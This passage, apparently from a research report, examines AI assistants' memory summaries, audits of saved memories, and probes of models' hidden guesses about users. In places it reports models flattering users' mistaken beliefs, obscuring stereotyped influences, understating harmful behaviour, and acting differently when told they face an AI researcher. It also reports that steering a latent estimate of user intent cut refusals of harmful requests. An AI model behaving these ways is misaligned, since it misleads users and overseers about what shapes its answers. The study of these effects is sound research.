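Google added a memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the summary sorts details about the user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and that it keeps a history of changes, which Facebook's preference page lacked. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge opened it in a browser outside the country, using a free account.

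Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says the summary lets people view, edit and delete what Gemini "understands about you", but doesn't say whether it covers everything. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it a "snapshot view", while *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) says people can see exactly what Gemini knows in a single window. "Snapshot view" is the safer description, since nobody outside Google has checked whether the summary is complete.

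Ellis did test a correction, however. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about owning two cats, and the summary included this fact in English. After Ellis typed a request to remove it, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats.

This is somewhat encouraging, because the correction changed Gemini's answers as well as the page. The leftover trace is harmless when the deleted fact is about cats, but it would matter more if someone had deleted an entry about a pregnancy and Gemini could still report that they had removed something about a baby. The test covered only one fact on one account, and it doesn't show whether Gemini would still suggest cat food or whether the fact would come back later. Google advises people who want to stop Gemini from using a past chat for personalisation to delete the chat itself. If they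 delete an email in a connected app, Gemini's behaviour may take days to change.

The two companies differ on advertising. Google states it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads and will say so clearly if that changes.

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes three controls that Claude, made by Anthropic, shares with ChatGPT and Gemini. Users can turn memory off, inspect and remove what the assistant has retained, or hold a conversation in a private mode that adds nothing to memory. They have to choose the private mode before they start, so someone who realises halfway through a chat that they have said too much must remove what was retained afterwards. Glasp, which sells a tool for saving notes and highlights and so has an interest in the comparison, reported that in April 2026 Claude kept its memory in readable files that users could edit. If so, users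 could check the stored text itself rather than a summary of it.

### The displays against the four tests

The table applies the four tests to ChatGPT's and Gemini's displays. "Not measured" means there seems to be no published test as of December 2026. Faithfulness applies only to displays that explain a particular answer or ad.

| Display | Accuracy | Completeness | Faithfulness | Effective correction |
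|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory summary | Not measured | Can be incomplete, according to OpenAI; size of the gap not measured | Does not apply | Not measured |
| ChatGPT Sources | Does not apply | Can be incomplete, according to OpenAI; size of the gap not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| ChatGPT ad topics | Not measured | Not measured | Does not apply | Not measured |
| ChatGPT "About this ad" | Does not apply | Not measured | Not measured | Does not apply |
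| Gemini memory summary | Not measured | Not measured | Does not apply | One journalist's test of one fact |

The lack of tests isn't evidence that the displays are bad, since Gemini's summary is only a month old and Tatar's tests of Google's preference page came three years after the page launched. But for now, people who rely on these displays are trusting the companies' descriptions of them.

Neither OpenAI nor Google describes any way of marking what a person said and what the system inferred. An assistant could therefore present "Ruth is vegetarian" and "Ruth is preparing for a baby" as equally certain, even though Ruth stated the first and the assistant guessed the second.

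### What OpenAI's memory scores measure

OpenAI's published scores for ChatGPT's memory measure only how well it uses what it remembers. razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* reports the change between the 2025 and 2026 versions.

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

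The Decoder also gives a 2024 score of 41.5% for recalling facts, so the improvement over two years is large.

Each test uses prompts whose right answer depends on something in the person's history. In OpenAI's example for the first, someone who has discussed their camera equipment asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT should recommend products that fit it. In the second, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. In the third, someone who has returned home from Singapore asks for a takeaway, and an assistant with a stale memory suggests restaurants in Singapore.

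These are sensible tests of whether memory is useful, but they don't test whether the summary is true or complete. They grade only ChatGPT's answers, so in principle it could score 100% with a blank summary page.

An assistant could also score well even if some of its memories about the user are wrong. Suppose it has 40 memories about Ruth and ten are wrong. If the test prompts concern only the other 30, the wrong ones won't lower its score. The test of staying current comes closest to measuring accuracy, since an outdated memory is false, but it also checks only the assistant's answers.

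In the 2026 test of preferences, ChatGPT failed about 29% of the time. The test prompts may be harder than ordinary questions, so the rate in everyday use could be lower. Still, even when ChatGPT's memory of someone is accurate, its answers may not always reflect it. If Ruth corrects her summary and then gets another suggestion for new parents, she can't tell whether her correction failed or ChatGPT overlooked it this time.

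### An audit of 2,050 saved memories

The most detailed audit of an assistant's memory so far covers the old list of saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The participants had used their legal right to request their data from OpenAI and then donated it. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved something to memory, along with the message that prompted it. They contained 2,050 such entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

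To find out who had initiated each memory entry, the researchers first searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected request.

A keyword search would wrongly count "which store sells prams?" as a request, and it could miss requests in other languages. The keywords listed in the paper are English, but 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. However, a later study that searched in four languages and allowed for typing errors found almost the same share, so the 96% figure is probably close to correct.

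OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so this behaviour did not break its stated rules. But people who thought of the list as things they had asked ChatGPT to remember were mostly mistaken.

### Sensitive details

OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the entries and found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. They put 7% in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry in these categories.

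These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but matched the model's only 74% of the time. Even so, there is a noticeable contrast with advertising in how sensitive information is handled. Google's ad-preference page seemed to filter out sensitive topics in 2022, whereas OpenAI now says on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if a person shares it, and Google says Gemini may use such information to personalise its answers.

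The researchers also found that 52% of entries described something psychological. One recorded a fear of failure, especially in major career decisions. But most of the psychological entries described what the researchers called desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries, described emotions.

### Is a memory true if the user said it?

Dash and colleagues used a language model to compare each entry with the person's history, to check whether the entries reflected what people had told ChatGPT.

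| How well the history supported the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers checked 50 of the model's ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some entries that the model rated unsupported may have been based on uploaded files it couldn't see. For example, one entry recorded a user's name that probably came from an uploaded file.

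The paper's headline figure is higher, with 84% of memories "directly grounded" in what users said, but it is weaker evidence. The figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the person's history. Common words will often match by chance, and the researchers counted earlier memories as part of the history, so one mistaken memory could make a later one look grounded. When they compared each memory only with the message that prompted it, the figure fell to 47%.

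Even the 77% does not measure accuracy, because nobody asked the participants whether the memories were true. In one case, a person asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The model rated this as weakly supported, although it is quite likely to be right. Conversely, if Ruth writes "I need a pram for a newborn" without mentioning that it is for a friend, and ChatGPT saves "User needs a pram for a newborn", the memory is misleading even though it matches her words almost exactly.

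So we can't compare the 77% with the 27–42% of interests that people rated clearly relevant on their ad-preference pages. Saved memories may well be more accurate than inferred interests, since people type so much about themselves directly. The roughly 23% of entries that went beyond a paraphrase, about seven for each person who had any memories, deserve more suspicion.

### Health information in conversations and memories

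Zaman and Hoque (2026) published a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, in September. They analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 7,051 memory entries from 766 of those people. They searched for requests in four languages and detected none behind 95.36% of the entries.

Using a very broad definition, a language model classified 21% of the conversations and 41% of the memory entries as containing personal health information. Of the entries counted, 62% contained details such as age, gender or occupation, which the researchers included as context for a health question. Another 17% concerned habits such as diet and exercise. Only 260 entries, under 4% of the total, fell mainly under symptoms or stigmatised conditions such as mental illness.

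The model also rated 82% of all entries as having no privacy risk, its lowest score. Those entries must include more than half of the ones it had classified as health information.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory turns temporary complaints into lasting traits. This is believable given their examples, in which a model replaced identifying details with invented ones. One entry begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough", but the person may have had the cough for only a week. On an old-style list, that entry would stay until somebody deleted it. The 2026 system is supposed to update such entries over time, but OpenAI's published examples are about trips, not illnesses.

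The researchers' own totals don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest health details. About the same share of conversations (3.62%) and memory entries (3.63%) had high or extreme risk scores. Symptoms made up 16% of the health information in conversations but 4% in memories, and stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. On these figures, ChatGPT saved the most private topics less readily than the others, though it did save some.

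This study's data end in February 2026, so they predate the new summary, as Dash's do. Both studies examined only ChatGPT, so their percentages can't be applied to Gemini, Claude, Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot. A new audit using the same method would be harder because the old system recorded each memory as a separate entry beside the message that prompted it, while the new one combines many conversations in the background.

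### Do people know about these pages and use them?

Many people may not look for a memory page because they misunderstand what memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for a single conversation, which would give them no reason to check later what ChatGPT remembered. Others thought ChatGPT added what they said to the model's training data, and several said they didn't know how it worked.

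One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The same person complained that ChatGPT announced when it had saved a memory but not when it had used one. The Sources feature now partly addresses that complaint. ChatGPT may not announce every save, however, since the "memory updated" notice did not always appear in Zaman and Hoque's own trials.

Participants also wanted to see what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inference. One participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database. The sample is too small and too young to show how common these views are, and the interviews predate the new displays.

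Xu and colleagues asked more specifically what people had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget. Their 146 US participants described 179 such incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Some categories were familiar from privacy law, but others, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, were not. A company that protects only the legal categories would miss these. The researchers recruited people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so the study can't show how many users feel this way.

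They then built a tool that lets people choose subjects in advance and keeps conversations about them out of memory. In a trial, 15 people described it as easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. This evidence is modest because the sample was small and the researchers were testing their own design. But the approach would avoid a weakness of preference pages, where people have to find each mistake after the system has made it.

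There seems to be no published count of how many people open or edit a memory summary. The nearest figure comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that 25 of their 80 participants had ever asked ChatGPT in a chat to save, change or forget something. Those 25 people made 84 such requests. Asking in a chat is probably easier than opening a settings page, because people can do it in the conversation they are already having. The participants were also regular users, with at least 100 conversations each.

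In March 2026, OpenAI reported "low dismissal rates" for ads without giving a number. People might leave an ad alone because they find it relevant, ignore it, or haven't noticed the menu. OpenAI and Google could count visits and edits from their own logs. Google did this for its ad-preference page within nine months of launching it.

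## Which differences between assistants and ad platforms matter?

The most helpful difference is that people can correct an assistant by talking to it, which removes most of the obstacles that kept them from correcting ad-preference pages. The most worrying difference is that an assistant also makes guesses about the user inside its network that aren't recorded in any stored memory, and it often describes them poorly when asked. Most of the other differences should reduce some of the old problems and worsen others.

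### Who pays for a wrong guess

When Facebook wrongly labels Ruth a new parent, the nappy brand pays for a wasted ad and Ruth loses almost nothing. The platform can still profit as long as such labels make ads more likely to reach interested people. An assistant that makes the same mistake gives Ruth a bad answer, and she may switch to a competitor if that happens often. Its maker therefore has more reason to get facts about her right, so the low ratings people gave their listed ad interests may not apply to an assistant's model of its user.

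A small study supports this. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people rated inferences a language model had made from their chat history and judged 77.2% accurate. In the advertising studies, people called 27–42% of their listed interests clearly relevant. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the sample was tiny and people may agree too readily with plausible statements about themselves. The 18 participants also rated about 16% of the inferences inaccurate, which would be roughly two in a list of 12.

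The incentive applies only to mistakes that users dislike. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that companies train models on people's ratings of answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. If Ruth's assistant infers that she distrusts her doctor and sides with her against him or her, Ruth may get bad advice and rate it highly.

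### Whether people notice mistakes

Most Facebook users didn't know that their list of interests existed, so they couldn't look for errors in it. An assistant can reveal a wrong guess in an answer. If it adds "for your baby" to a packing list, Ruth will notice and have a reason to object. Users should catch mistakes like this much more often with assistants than with preference pages.

Other wrong guesses leave no such phrase. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with a request for five films. In one conversation of each pair, the user gave hints associated with a race, gender or age group without naming it. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was white changed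 none of them.

A person in such a conversation would see five plausible films and could not tell which five they would otherwise have got. The tailoring is harder to notice than a badly targeted ad, such as a nappy ad shown to someone without children, because a tailored answer looks like an ordinary one.

### A few sentences instead of hundreds of labels

Ruth might need half an hour to clean up a Facebook list, but she could read an assistant's memory summary in a minute or two, so more people should finish it. A sentence can also include context that a label can't. "Asked about prams, possibly for a friend" would be more accurate than "New Parents", and it would show Ruth which part of the inference was uncertain.

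But fluent prose makes some errors harder to catch. Odd entries such as "Kayaking" made people sceptical of their Facebook lists, and a well-written summary is less likely to contain them. Suppose a summary reads, "Ruth is an organised planner who is preparing for a baby and prefers practical gifts." If Ruth weren't preparing for a baby, she would notice that mistake. But she might well accept "organised planner" even if it were wrong, because it is flattering and hard to check, much as people accepted computer-written personality profiles.

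Summaries are also harder for outsiders to check. Researchers could count the labels on a preference page and ask people about each one. With a paragraph, they first have to decide how many claims it makes, and they may disagree about whether "organised planner" is one claim or two. Assistants will therefore probably do better on plain facts that people read and can correct, and worse on traits that people are unsure about.

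### Intimate conversation as the source

An ad platform may infer from someone's browsing that they are in debt, while an assistant may learn it because they described it in detail. Direct statements should make the assistant's stored facts more accurate, but they also make those facts more sensitive.

Some people want this closeness. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees expected an assistant with memory to feel "like someone who knows you", and another wanted it to remember what they had confided. But in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference they rated, although average comfort was fairly high. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

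The earlier finding that accurate profiles can still upset people therefore seems to apply to assistants too, as does the temptation for companies to leave out the most surprising guesses.

Dash and colleagues propose acting before the assistant has inferred anything. They trained models to reword a question so that it reveals less about the person asking, and more than 94% of the reworded questions prevented a sensitive attribution while keeping the meaning. This could work well for Ruth's question about prams, but it would work less well for someone who wants advice about their own debts, since that advice depends on the details.

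### When the assistant carries ads

Assistants largely avoid the incentives of ad platforms, but showing ads brings those incentives back. ChatGPT now shows ads to some users, and the findings about ad platforms apply almost unchanged to the topics it uses to choose them. OpenAI can profit from wrong guesses about users, and it has a reason to leave inferences out of its explanations. Removing a topic also may not stop the ads.

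The effect on the memory summary depends on how separate the two systems are. If both use the same memories, the company will have mixed incentives. Deleting the guess "preparing for a baby" would improve the answers Ruth gets, but that guess might still be worth money to a nappy brand.

Ads based on conversations may also bother people more than ads based on browsing. Kim and colleagues suggest that people judge ad targeting by the same rules as gossip. If so, someone who confides in an assistant and then sees a related ad could easily feel that the assistant has passed on a secret, even if the advertiser never received the conversation.

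### Guesses that no memory records

An assistant can infer things about the user from the current conversation, even if every stored memory has been deleted. Choi and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model may treat the person as French and give the rate for the euro, although nothing in its memory records a nationality.

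Such guesses are common enough to matter. Dash and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations that had each produced at least one saved memory. About 9% of users' messages in those conversations triggered a saved memory, but the other 91% could still affect later answers.

The guess exists only in the network's activity, the long lists of numbers the model computes as text passes through its layers. It resembles the unnamed numbers a recommendation system uses to describe Ruth, but researchers can partly translate it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activity.

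To build a probe for age, researchers collect conversations with users whose age group they know and record the activity at one layer of the network as a list of numbers. They then find the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the age groups. For a new conversation, the probe computes the same weighted sum and outputs a guess, such as "older adult, 80%".

Chen and colleagues (2024) were the first to show users such readings, on a dashboard called TalkTuner. They had language models play users of known age, gender, education and wealth. They then added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the activity of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Probes reading this activity identified the right group 94–98% of the time.

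The researchers could also use the probes to change the model's guess about the user. Each probe's weights define a direction in the network's activity, such as "wealthy". If they add a multiple of that direction while the model is writing, the model answers as though the user were wealthier, although the conversation has not changed.

Nineteen people tried a chatbot with the dashboard beside it. They watched its guesses about them change as they typed, set the guesses to other values, and compared the resulting answers. This helped them find biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The gender guess was less accurate for women than for men, so women would have to correct it more often.

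TalkTuner was much better for users than an ad-preference page because they could change a setting and ask their question again straight away. Someone who removes an interest from Facebook's page may wait weeks without learning whether it made a difference. TalkTuner's users still had to be careful about crediting the setting for a different answer, since a chatbot's answers can vary even when nobody changes a setting.

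### Did the probes detect the person or the words?

A probe that classifies a user as wealthy may have detected only mentions of expensive things. Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's creators, raised this problem in a talk with the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which the probe classified as a sign of wealth. A fair test would include users who mention expensive things but aren't wealthy, such as someone who washes Rolls-Royces for a living.

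Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple text classifier on TalkTuner's conversations, using only short sequences of words or characters and no access to the language model. The classifier identified users' attributes correctly 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes did. Because the role-played users' writing revealed their attributes, Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

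The steering experiments are better evidence, because changing the model's internal activity changed its answers. They still don't settle the question, because a direction that represented only "expensive things" could also lead to a more luxurious holiday plan.

Later work used more realistic conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of probes. The first were trained on conversations that stated or heavily hinted at the user's attributes. The second were trained on conversations not scripted to reveal them, mostly real chats or attempts to defeat a model's safety rules. The table gives the range of scores across three open models, where 1 is perfect.

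| What the probe learned from | Tested on scripted cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A probe that is almost perfect in the laboratory can therefore read ordinary chats poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the second kind of probe, because those probes had learned to predict the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the researchers also used such answers as the correct ones for natural conversations.

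Holmov and colleagues then compressed the activity into 128 numbers and rewrote the guesses. On one version of Llama, this changed the model's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The rewrites also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so a control that corrected Ruth's parental status this way might also alter the guess about her age.

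Some of the model's guesses had serious effects. When the researchers shifted its guess about a user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. If the effect also works in the other direction, a user the model misclassifies as hostile may get more refusals without learning why.

Choi and colleagues used a different standard, the model's own guess about the user, which they inferred from its behaviour. For example, they asked it to write a biography of the user and noted the gender it used. They then trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activity. In real conversations, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the first model's behaviour 73% of the time.

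The 73% is the more relevant figure for a display. A dashboard that shows a wrong guess about the user can still report the model correctly, as long as the model is acting on that guess. The 61% would be a poor score for a claim about the person, but a display with a score of 73% could also often misreport the model.

Most of these studies used open models that are much smaller than the leading assistants. Outsiders can't run the same tests on ChatGPT or Gemini because they can't see the network's activity. OpenAI and Google could run them, but neither company shows that activity to users.

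### Correcting an assistant by talking

Ruth can correct an assistant by writing, "The pram was for a friend. I don't have children." She doesn't need a settings page, where she might set a confusing switch the wrong way. She can also explain the mistake, which a "remove" button never let her do, and the explanation could keep the system from making the same inference the next time she mentions a pram.

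For these reasons, people will probably correct assistants far more often than they corrected ad-preference pages. Nearly a third of the people in Dash's audit had asked ChatGPT to save, change or forget something, not counting ordinary corrections during a chat.

A plain statement from the user also seems to change the model's picture of them quickly within a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested a small version of Llama and found that its internal guess about the user's age changed at once when the user announced a change. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three models, in which some users stated their age, gender, race or social class and then discussed neutral topics. After six more exchanges, probes still identified the stated group from Llama's activity more than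 90% of the time, though with another model, OLMo, the figure for age had fallen to 67%.

Corrections were less likely to last when the conversation seemed to contradict them. In some of the simulations, a user introduced himself as a man and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with women, such as clothing design. With Llama, the probes indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these cases. That percentage is uncertain because the probes were trained on stated attributes, and probes of that kind did badly on natural conversations in Holmov's study. But the third model, Gemma, also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in its written answers, by 8–26 percentage points. If Ruth says she has no children and then keeps asking about her friend's baby, the assistant could return to its old guess.

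Asking a model to ignore something may be less effective than telling it a fact. Yan and colleagues told models to ignore demographics and compared this with removing the demographic signal from the network's activity. In one model, removing the signal had 2.5 to 9.2 times as much effect as the instruction. In another, the instruction did almost nothing and sometimes moved the recommendations slightly towards the stereotype. "I don't have children" is therefore probably a safer correction than "Don't make assumptions about my family."

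Unlike a settings page, an assistant will usually reply that it has understood a correction, whether or not the correction reaches its stored memory or changes later answers. That reply could satisfy people even if nothing changes, much as random settings did on the experimental social media feed.

### Can an assistant describe its own assumptions?

An assistant's account of what it assumes about a user is not reliable enough to replace a test of its behaviour. It should be fairly good at repeating a saved memory, since it can read the text, but less reliable at reporting guesses that exist only inside the network.

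*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users had stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked about the influence of their identity, the chatbots' replies obscured it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar gap. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian interests, probes read "Asian" from Gemma's activity 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. But when simulated users asked questions such as "What is my race?", none of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. After one of the stereotyped conversations, however, Llama wrote a story in which the user attends a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

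Declining to guess someone's race is sensible in itself, and companies may well train models to do so. But a user who gets no guess will probably conclude that the model hasn't made one, and so will have no reason to correct the model.

The form of the question affects the model's answer. In Choi's study, asking the model for the user's gender gave the right answer 56% of the time, not much worse than the decoder's 61%. Holmov and colleagues got usable answers by forcing the model to choose from a list, so it could not decline. A company could ask such questions in the background and show users the answers, though it would still have to check them against behaviour.

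Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could in principle reveal what they assume about the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models that the user was a well-known AI researcher and compared their behaviour with how they treated ordinary users. Nearly all became less confident about their own conduct and graded answers more harshly. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still changed.

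Those shifts were mostly small, and a model wouldn't recognise Ruth by name. For some Claude models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the user. One new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did mention the user's identity 63% of the time. Still, the result is a reason not to treat reasoning that never mentions the user as evidence that the user made no difference.

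Models are also poor at describing their own behaviour more generally. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models predicted they would act with how they did act. The predictions were weak, and they understated harmful behaviour. What little they got right seemed to be about AI assistants in general rather than the particular model. If Ruth asks her assistant what it assumes about her, she may get a reasonable description of what assistants tend to do.

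There is some evidence that models' self-descriptions are not always invented. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes notice and name a concept that researchers have planted in their internal activity. But it also notes that conversation alone cannot separate real introspection from invention, so users, who have only the conversation, cannot tell which they are getting.

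Ruth could try an indirect question, but this can mislead her too. Choi and colleagues found that when asked to write a story about the user, one version of Llama nearly always made the main character female, whatever the conversation had been about. A better method is to run her own version of the paired test that outsiders could run on ChatGPT's Sources list. With memory off, she could ask for restaurants in several new chats and mention the pram in only half of them. A consistent difference in the recommendations would suggest that mentioning the pram affects them, which the assistant might not have told her.
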